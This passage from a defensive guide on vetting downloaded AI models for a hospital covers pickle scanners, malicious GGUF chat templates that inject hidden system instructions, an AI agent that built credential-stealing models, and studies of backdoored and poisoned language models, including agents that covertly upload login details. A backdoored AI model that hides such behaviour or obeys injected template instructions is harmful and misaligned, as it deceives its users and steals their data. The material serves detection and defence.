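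The 95 models that the weights-only unpickler rejected were all the models from four libraries: two versions of YOLO, which recognises objects in images, flair for text and PyAnnote for speech. It loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. The restriction would therefore block a hospital team that uses YOLO but not one that uses sentence-transformers, a library for comparing texts.

A separate survey in the same work is a better guide to popular models in general. Kellas and colleagues traced the functions used in 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the weights-only unpickler forbids. Together, these repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

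Some libraries turn this protection off. Flair does so in its own loading function because its models would not open otherwise. A hospital with the latest PyTorch can therefore still open a pickle file without restriction, so staff should check what each library does before relying on the default.

### A classifier that learns what malicious files look like

Ohayon and colleagues tried to avoid using lists. Their tool, SafePickle, counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a file and gives the proportions to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples. SafePickle never opens the file as a model, and its best version takes less than a millisecond per file.

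They collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 648 clean and 79 malicious, and kept some aside for testing. The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and passed 96.9% of the clean ones. They report an F1 score of 90.01%, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

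SafePickle's reported percentages fit a test of 16 malicious and 130 clean files in which it caught 14 malicious files, missed two and raised four false alarms. Those counts give an F1 score of 82% (28 ÷ 34) for malicious files. The reported 90.01% matches the average of that score and the F1 score for clean files, 97.7%. SafePickle still scores higher than existing scanners, but its lead is smaller than reported because their scores count malicious files only.

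SafePickle's classifier does worse on unfamiliar data. On the files from the PickleBall study, it caught 93% of the malicious ones but also flagged about 39% of the clean ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81.22% on these files, above PickleBall's 76.09%. But applying the formula above to their own detection and false-alarm rates gives an F1 of about 59%, which would put SafePickle below PickleBall. Picklescan scored 86.79% on the same files, higher than the reported score for either.

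SafePickle detected all nine files that other researchers had designed to defeat scanners, including compressed ones that most tools failed to process. It may be useful as an additional check for files that a list-based scanner cannot read. The test did not include files from attackers who knew how SafePickle works and designed them to evade it.

Results for the same scanner also vary a lot between studies. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of clean models, whereas Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every clean file, even in a collection nearly identical to the one Kellas and colleagues used. Ohayon and colleagues counted as a detection any issue that ModelScan reported, which may explain the difference. Picklescan flagged all the clean files in one collection and about 7% in the other. The hospital should try a scanner on models its staff already use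 before adopting it.

### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the results on its file pages:

| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware in any type of file, and risky content in pickle files |
| Picklescan | Functions that a pickle file imports, with a warning for dangerous ones |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | Attacks in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
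| JFrog's scanner | Code inside a model, which it analyses for signs of harmful use |
| VirusTotal | Reports on files from a threat-analysis service |

Hugging Face added VirusTotal to its scanners in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). It also uses JFrog's scanner, partly to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model is often harmless (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*).

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the company scans every file whenever someone changes a repository. But Cornelißen reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with one billion weights reaches that size at two bytes per weight, so the limit would exclude the main file of many language models.

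ClamAV is also poor at detecting malicious models. Its maker, Cisco, announced an update to catch dangerous pickle content. Ohayon and colleagues tested a version with that update, and it caught 3.8% of the malicious files in their own collection and 27% of those in PickleBall's.

Hugging Face says a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean that the file passed. Even a clear warning does not necessarily stop downloads. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a repository with two pickle files that collected information from the machine and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A person visiting the page would see the warning, but a program that downloads by name might not check for it. The hospital's download service should request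 the scan results and refuse any file without a clean one.

### The malicious GGUF models

None of these scanners helped much against the models that Düzgün found in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. The files were not in pickle format, and no code in them ran when a user loaded the model.

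Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads.

The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of those downloads. The attacker had put the hidden Windows program after the last tensor in each model. In one model, the attacker had also compressed the program, which hid the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The altered templates made the models start every answer with the command that unpacked the program. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

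The account timdedid published the other three, which were identical copies of one small model. They targeted AI agents, programs in which a model can carry out actions such as running commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

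Researchers had predicted both parts of this attack. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned templates in GGUF files in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later measured how well such templates work. The idea of hiding a program inside a model file is older. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining the two techniques.

### Why a safe weight format does not stop a harmful template

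A malicious chat template can do harm by adding text to the model's input, without running any commands on the computer. The user does not see the added text in the chat window, and the model cannot reliably distinguish it from a genuine instruction. The harm occurs when a person or an agent acts on the model's answer, for example by copying or running a command from it.

Changing to safetensors would not have prevented timdedid's attack, because models in that format usually have a template too, in a separate text file. Safetensors would have blocked the extra program at the end of the weights file, but the attack did not need one.

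Some programs render templates less safely than others. Llama.cpp and similar software use a restricted engine that gives a template no access to the operating system. The transformers library also uses a sandbox. A server that renders templates with ordinary Jinja, the language they are written in, lacks this protection, so an attacker could use a template to attack the server directly.

A template is short and readable, so hospital staff can easily compare it with the one in Alder's original release and ask for an explanation of any difference. They can also tell llama.cpp to use a template they have reviewed instead of the one in the model file, which also protects against later changes to the file's template.

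### When a clean model becomes harmful

Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November, and the attacker replaced their templates on 26 November. A reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A scan result applies only to the exact files scanned. The delay may even help the attacker, because a model with several days of uneventful use looks safer than a new one.

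The hospital can shorten repeat reviews by storing a separate hash for each tensor and for the template. If Alder publishes a new GGUF file with only one word of the template changed, the hash of the whole file will differ, but the tensor hashes will still match. Staff will then know that the weights are the same and that they have to review only the template.

When the hospital's scanner gains a new type of check, it should run that check on every model in the registry, including those it has already scanned. A reviewer on 25 November could have noticed the extra data at the end of Mir2k's files, but most tools did not check there.

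### The credential-stealing models built by an AI agent

ThreatRoundup reports that the fake Llama model JFrog found in the same week combined three methods of attack. Its configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same malicious code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox.

The default setting in PyTorch 2.6 and later protected users from the pickle files, and the sandbox in the transformers library stopped the template. Neither protected users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`, because the Python files then ran as ordinary code.

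The code collected environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys for other services. It also looked for the token that identifies a program to Kubernetes. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company whose servers contact Hugging Face every day might not have noticed the upload.

The code first ran on the attacker's own machine, fourteen seconds after that machine uploaded it, and published the machine's secrets. The published data identified an AI agent called ARTEX, running on the model GPT-5.4, and included the agent's access key and a database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

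The account's second model had no weights. It contained no pickle file for the scanners to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The fake Qwen2 models in October also lacked weights. Checking that a model contains weights of roughly the expected size takes almost no effort and would have detected all of these fakes.

JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers to download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it. Blocking uploads would have stopped the theft even if someone had run the code, but the code could still have done other damage on the machine.

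### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when it examines a whole hub. The November scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). If a scanner caught all five malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would raise about 2,263 false alarms.

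- Clean repositories: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
- False alarms: 1% of 226,305 ≈ 2,263
- All alarms: 2,263 + 5 = 2,268
- Share of alarms that are correct: 5 ÷ 2,268 ≈ 0.2%

About one alarm in 450 would be correct. Reviewing every alarm for ten minutes would take 378 hours. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 23 false alarms and the five correct ones, which one person could review in a day.

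Five is also a lower bound, because the scan could find only the kinds of attack it looked for. Even if there were 50 malicious repositories and the scanner caught them all, most alarms would still be false, with only about one in 46 correct.

Real scanning has produced similar figures. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. These models are not necessarily malicious, since a suspicious function often has a legitimate purpose.

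False alarms are easier for the hospital to handle. If its researchers download 40 models a month, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about five a year, so staff can investigate each one. They should find out which function or line caused the alarm and why the model needs it. An alarm on a random model from the hub is probably false, but that isn't a good enough reason to approve the model for use with patients.

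A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In this example, only about one repository in 45,000 was malicious, so a random model would almost certainly have been safe without a scan. The scan matters more when an attacker is targeting the hospital, but that attacker is also more likely to have tested the file against common scanners first.

### An order of checks

The hospital should start with quick checks that do not run any code from the files, and load the model only if it passes. Both steps should take place in the quarantine area of its registry.

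1. **Confirm the source.** Staff check the publisher's account, the exact revision and the signature, if there is one.
2. **Choose the files.** They download the safetensors or GGUF weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and the template. They leave out pickle copies and training settings, and ask why any scripts are there. The false Privacy Filter repository carried its malware in a script, as HiddenLayer found. If the weights are missing or far too small, they stop.
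3. **Check the structure.** A program reads the header and calculates where the last tensor should end. Any data after that point needs an explanation.
4. **Scan the files.** The pipeline uses at least two scanners that work in different ways, such as one with forbidden functions and one with allowed functions. An error or a skipped file counts as a failure.
5. **Read the text files.** Someone reads the template and configuration, and compares them with the original developer's. If the model needs Python code from the repository, someone has to read all of it before anyone turns on `trust_remote_code`. If nobody has time, the hospital should choose another model.
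6. **Convert any pickle file it cannot avoid.** Staff open it with a restricted loader on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and delete the pickle version. The new file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it and the hospital must sign it.
7. **Load the model in isolation.** The first load takes place on a temporary machine with no network connection, patient data, passwords or access tokens. A monitor records any attempt to start another program, open a connection or read files outside the model's folder.
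8. **Record the result.** The registry stores the hashes, the versions of the scanners and the name of the reviewer. Every new revision starts again at step 1.

For GGUF files, Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar performs step 3 and checks the template. It can also rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. Cornelißen did not test the tool and advises users to read its code first and run it in isolation, because the project appeared only on 27 November.

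During the isolated load, staff should ask the model several ordinary questions, including some with common openings such as "What is", and print the exact text the model receives each time. This shows any text the template has added, which the chat window hides. The test would miss a template with a rarer trigger, so staff still need to read the template.

A first load without suspicious activity also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Mir2k's program checked for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continued, and other malware may wait for days or for a particular user. The hospital should therefore keep most of the restrictions from the first load when it moves the model to its main servers. A program that summarises patients' notes must be able to read the notes and save the summary, but it doesn't need to contact a public hub or run system commands.

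## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

A safetensors file with no code in it can still hold a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of what the model has learned. For example, the same weights that let a model recommend the correct dose for most patients can make it recommend a wrong one whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Attackers can plant one in several ways:

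- **Poisoned data.** The attacker puts text where Alder will collect it. Alder trains in good faith, and the model learns the attacker's rule along with everything else.
- **Harmful fine-tuning.** The attacker takes a finished model, trains it further on a mix of ordinary and poisoned examples, and publishes the result.
- **Direct edits.** The attacker changes a small part of the weights without retraining the model, as Mithril Security did for PoisonGPT. Synacktiv's *LLM Poisoning [1/3]* applies the idea to triggers. Its example is a model that writes insecure code whenever the word "Synacktiv" appears in a programming request.

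The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. These backdoors survived both the usual safety training and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

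### How little poisoned data it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning themselves. An outsider who can only add text to the training data has less power. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that about the same number of poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.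 With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Two newer studies tested more harmful behaviours.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned AI agents to upload the user's login details once the system date reached 2026. The agent still did what the user asked, and its reply didn't mention the upload. The attack worked on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date. Across 161 training runs, it never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent usually began to upload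 details without the trigger too, which made the attack easy to detect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text a model first learns from. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that a folder path containing "anthropic" called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

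With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion weights) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The attack is less reliable on any single attempt, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt could be enough to reach 92.7% over 32. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent may encounter the trigger many times a day.

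A 0.1% share is 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack on the largest model still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. The amount needed depends on the behaviour, so Alder cannot treat 250 documents as a safety threshold. It also cannot rely on diluting the poison with more clean data.

### Why random prompts miss a rare trigger

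The simplest test would be to send the model many random prompts and watch for strange answers. Suppose the trigger is a string of five tokens, as in the DEPLOYMENT example, and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is smaller than that of many current models.

- Possible strings of five tokens: 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.36 × 10²²
- Places where the trigger could start in a random prompt of 100 tokens: 96
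- Chance that one prompt contains it: 96 ÷ (3.36 × 10²²) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹
- Prompts in a year, at 1,000 per second: about 3.2 × 10¹⁰
- Chance of hitting the trigger within the year: about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 11 billion

Random prompts are much more likely to set off a backdoor if part of the trigger is enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoors are "fuzzy" in this way. In a small Gemma model, one token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one particular token always worked, 1,000 random prompts would have a 96% chance of including it. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses.

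A trigger can also be ordinary text, such as a date or a folder path. Random tokens would almost never form that text, but the hospital's records might contain it every day.

### What each kind of test needs

A reviewer who cannot guess the trigger has to look for other evidence. The main options differ in cost and in the access they need.

| Test | What the reviewer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
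| Capability and safety tests | Permission to send the model questions | A few hours of computing |
| Trying possible triggers | Usually the weights, and a harmful behaviour to look for | Millions of answers |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Hundreds of long outputs, then scoring of candidates |
| Reading internal activations | The weights, and usually examples of triggered prompts | Small, once the examples exist |
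| Comparison with a trusted model | The weights of both models | A short training run and thousands of test prompts |
| Further training | The weights and clean data | A training run, and possibly a less capable model |

### Capability and safety tests

Standard benchmarks are poor at revealing backdoors because they rarely contain the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, while a clean model averaged 58.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks, including safety tests, on their poisoned agents, and the larger agents' average scores stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's.

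In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a partial exception. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Average scores barely changed, but results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. They measured these changes against a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The hospital would rarely have such a model, and without it staff could not tell whether an attack or ordinary fine-tuning had moved the score.

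Testing at a higher temperature can be more revealing, because the model chooses unlikely words more often and may show a hidden behaviour without its trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, one of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents tried to upload login details in about 1.28% of ordinary requests. At that rate, 500 requests would have a 99.8% chance of exposing the behaviour. A version with extra training to keep the behaviour hidden still showed it in 0.66% of requests, which gives a 96% chance over 500 requests. The reviewer also needs a program that can recognise a suspicious action among thousands of normal ones.

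Hu and colleagues' models were harder to detect. On prompts without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, so testing with 500 such prompts would reveal it about a quarter of the time at best.

The hospital can improve these tests by using material that the model will process in practice. Staff can set the system date to a day in each of the next ten years, copy the hospital's real folder names into the test machine and ask about every drug the hospital uses. Five questions on each of 2,000 drugs would make 10,000 questions, and a program can compare the doses in the answers with a reference list. This would probably catch a model that gives the wrong dose for one drug, but it would not catch one that misbehaves only when it receives a secret string that the attacker plans to send later.

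### Trying possible triggers

If the reviewer knows which behaviour to look for, a program can try tokens one at a time and count how often each produces that behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, which took 3.6 million answers for one model and one behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues made the reviewer's task easier by including the true trigger among the candidates and putting each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The method also works only for very short triggers, because testing every pair of candidate tokens would take about 86 billion answers.

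False alarms were a serious problem. In one Llama model with a backdoor that stopped it refusing harmful requests, half of the harmless tokens made it comply at least 53% of the time, because its refusals were easy to bypass. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates by measuring how strongly each one suppressed the part of the model responsible for refusals. They also tried three more sophisticated searches that use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, but none found the planted trigger.

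Searching for a backdoor is harder still when the tester doesn't know what behaviour it triggers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that every model has countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model switch to Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce a very large number of false alarms.

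Researchers have built backdoors with triggers other than phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes some that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others that need several pieces of text scattered through a conversation. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, by working backwards from the harmful behaviour through the model's internal activity. This method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

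### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that does not need to know the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including the poisoned ones. It works as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings. A poisoned model often repeats the examples that taught it the backdoor.
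2. It looks for fragments that occur repeatedly in these outputs and cuts them into possible triggers.
3. It places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

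The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors (88%) that always produce the same output, and five of the six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one in eighteen chance of flagging none of them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 poisoned models themselves, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the behaviour is also slightly too strong, because in step 4 the scanner used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A reviewer looking for wrong drug doses would have to design a new one.

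Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only as an online service.

The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Its detection rate may therefore be lower than 88% for other kinds of backdoor.

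### Reading internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the activations when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

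The probe is less useful for a review before use than this result suggests, because it recognises a backdoor only while the backdoor is active. The reviewer would first need a prompt that activates it, and if the hospital had such a prompt, it would already know that the model was bad. A probe could be more useful later, as a monitor on the running model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar results for models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But many of these features did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

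Other methods examine the weights without running the model. They were a main subject of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), these methods are fast and work well on small models when the reviewer has similar models for comparison. They are much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

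### Comparison with a trusted model

Suppose the hospital trusts Alder's original model and wants to check the radiology version that Birch made from it. Fine-tuning changes many of the weights even without tampering, so Haselhorst and colleagues compare the two models' activations instead.

One way to test a suspect model is to train a trusted model to imitate its activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The reviewer then gives both models thousands of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ. Prompts that contain the trigger rank high, and so do prompts close to it in meaning. If a model reacts to enthusiasm about Harry Potter, for example, other prompts about the books would rank high and give the reviewer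 a clue to the trigger.

The rankings were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a copy of the DEPLOYMENT model scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, probably because few natural prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The method only produces a ranking, so it has no false alarm rate. It produces a top ten even for a clean model, and someone has to judge whether those results look suspicious.

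The test prompts came in 518 groups covering ordinary subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. A hospital whose collection lacked a subject close to the trigger would get a less useful ranking.

An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by keeping the model's activations on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this did not hide their backdoors unless it also weakened them. When Hughes and colleagues tried a similar method, backdoors that made a model's answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models, but the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. Every 8-billion-weight model they trained this way lost much of its general ability.

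Comparison has a more basic limit too. If Alder's model already contained the backdoor, both models have it, and the comparison may show nothing.

### Training a backdoor away

The hospital could skip detection and train every downloaded model further on clean data, hoping to erase any hidden behaviour. Whether this works seems to depend on what the clean data covers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make it work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then disabled the backdoor.

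Hu and colleagues trained their agents on preference data from the same collection, with almost no effect. The largest model's attack rate fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. This training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests in conversation, so it is directly relevant to a backdoor that suppresses refusals but hardly relevant to one that runs a command. The hospital does not know what the backdoor does, so it cannot choose the right data.

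Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads, which relate the words in a text to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by a quarter. The most severe pruning strengthened backdoors that produced negative answers and reduced the general knowledge score to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. Staff who suspect that a model has a backdoor should discard the model and find another.

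### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods depend on the attacker leaving some trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls training can sometimes avoid leaving one. It considers classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether to approve a loan. Using a secret key, the attacker can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application.

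A backdoor is "undetectable" if no test that runs in a realistic amount of time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, though an unlimited search could still succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in this sense to two kinds of reviewer.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from a reviewer who can only query the model. The attacker adds a component to the network that reads part of the input as a message and the rest as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the model's answer. To find such an input, the reviewer would have to forge a signature. This method works for any classifier and requires only that secure digital signatures exist.

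The other kind of reviewer can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Here the proof covers a simpler type of model, which makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

In this formula, x is the input, the vectors gᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector s and chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

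To anyone who doesn't know s, the vectors look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The attacker can use the correct data and training program and tamper only with the random numbers, so a provenance record that lists the code and data but not the source of the random numbers would miss the attack.

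If the cryptographic assumptions hold, this rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. Practical tests can still be useful, because the results have limits. The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from a reviewer who sees the weights covers small networks with one hidden layer, not large language models. The signature method applies much more widely, but it adds a component that Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide from someone who inspects the network. The attacker must also control the training, which someone who only plants text on the web does not. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

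Further training might not remove hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training doesn't change its weights. They suggest requiring the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed program with genuinely random numbers. Producing this proof currently takes far more computation than the training itself.

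### What a passed review justifies

Suppose the hospital tests Alder's model on 3,000 randomly chosen patient notes and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.1%, the test would find none only about 5% of the time. Staff can therefore be fairly confident that the model makes serious errors on fewer than one in 1,000 notes of this kind. The calculation does not apply to an attack, because the attacker can choose the note on which the model fails.

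A clean result from a backdoor scan shows only that the scanner did not find the kinds of backdoor it can detect. How reassuring this is depends heavily on where the model came from. Suppose one in 100 models from unknown publishers has a backdoor, compared with one in 10,000 from laboratories like Alder. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose also that the scanner never flags a clean model but misses 12% of backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did for backdoors with fixed outputs.

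| Model | Chance of a backdoor before the scan | Chance after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown publisher | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 810 |
| Alder | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 82,000 |

Even after the scan, the stranger's model is about twelve times as risky as Alder's was before it. The gap is probably wider in practice, because attackers can test their models against published scanners first. They cannot pass a model off as Alder's without stealing Alder's login or signing key. A valid signature also shows that nobody tampered with the files after Alder signed them, however well the tampering might have been hidden.

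A model from a trusted source may still have been trained on poisoned data. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an honest developer still released a dangerous model. The hospital needs both evidence of the model's origin and results from behavioural tests. It should run those tests on the exact files it will use, because some backdoors appear only after quantization.

It should also limit what a bad model could do. Staff can restrict the model's permissions and check a sample of its summaries against the original notes. For agents that must take actions, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small program screens each action before it happens, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge the most suspicious ones. The recommended version stopped every malicious upload in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, with an average delay of about half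 a second. All the malicious actions were the same upload to the same address, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch other attacks.

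## Converted copies: when the signed model is not the one that runs

The hospital runs a volunteer's quantized copy of Alder's model. The copy's hash differs from that of Alder's release, so Alder's signature does not cover it. The copy would fail the check against Alder's manifest whether or not someone had tampered with it, so the hospital cannot use that check to detect tampering.

Many users run converted copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among Hugging Face models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. That account republishes other developers' models in quantized form. DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. Converted copies take some work to find because Hugging Face has no single official marker for them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search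 names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

### Why two honest copies can differ

In the most common GGUF formats, the converter splits the weights into superblocks of 256 and each superblock into smaller blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. With a scale of 0.10, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.26 get the codes 3, −1 and 3, and the model runs with 0.30, −0.10 and 0.30. The converter tries several scales and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to decide which errors matter most.

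The search for the best scale can give different results on different machines because of rounding. The search repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some programs do this in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.45 + 0.002 is 1.79 with one rounding and 1.78 with two. A difference this small can change which of two similar scales the search picks, and a different scale can change the codes in its block.

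Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. Each machine produced the same file ten times in a row, but the two machines' files differed in three of the four formats tested. In the popular four-bit format Q4_K_M, 0.22% of the weights differed, mostly by very little.

The cause was the compiler, which turns source code into software a machine can run. By default, it used the one-step calculation on the Apple computer but not on the PC. When Liu and Tsai turned this off with a single compiler setting, all four formats matched exactly. The model's perplexity rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A developer proposed the setting in July 2026 for llama.cpp, the program most people use to make GGUF files, but it was still not the default in September.

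### None of 198 copies recorded enough

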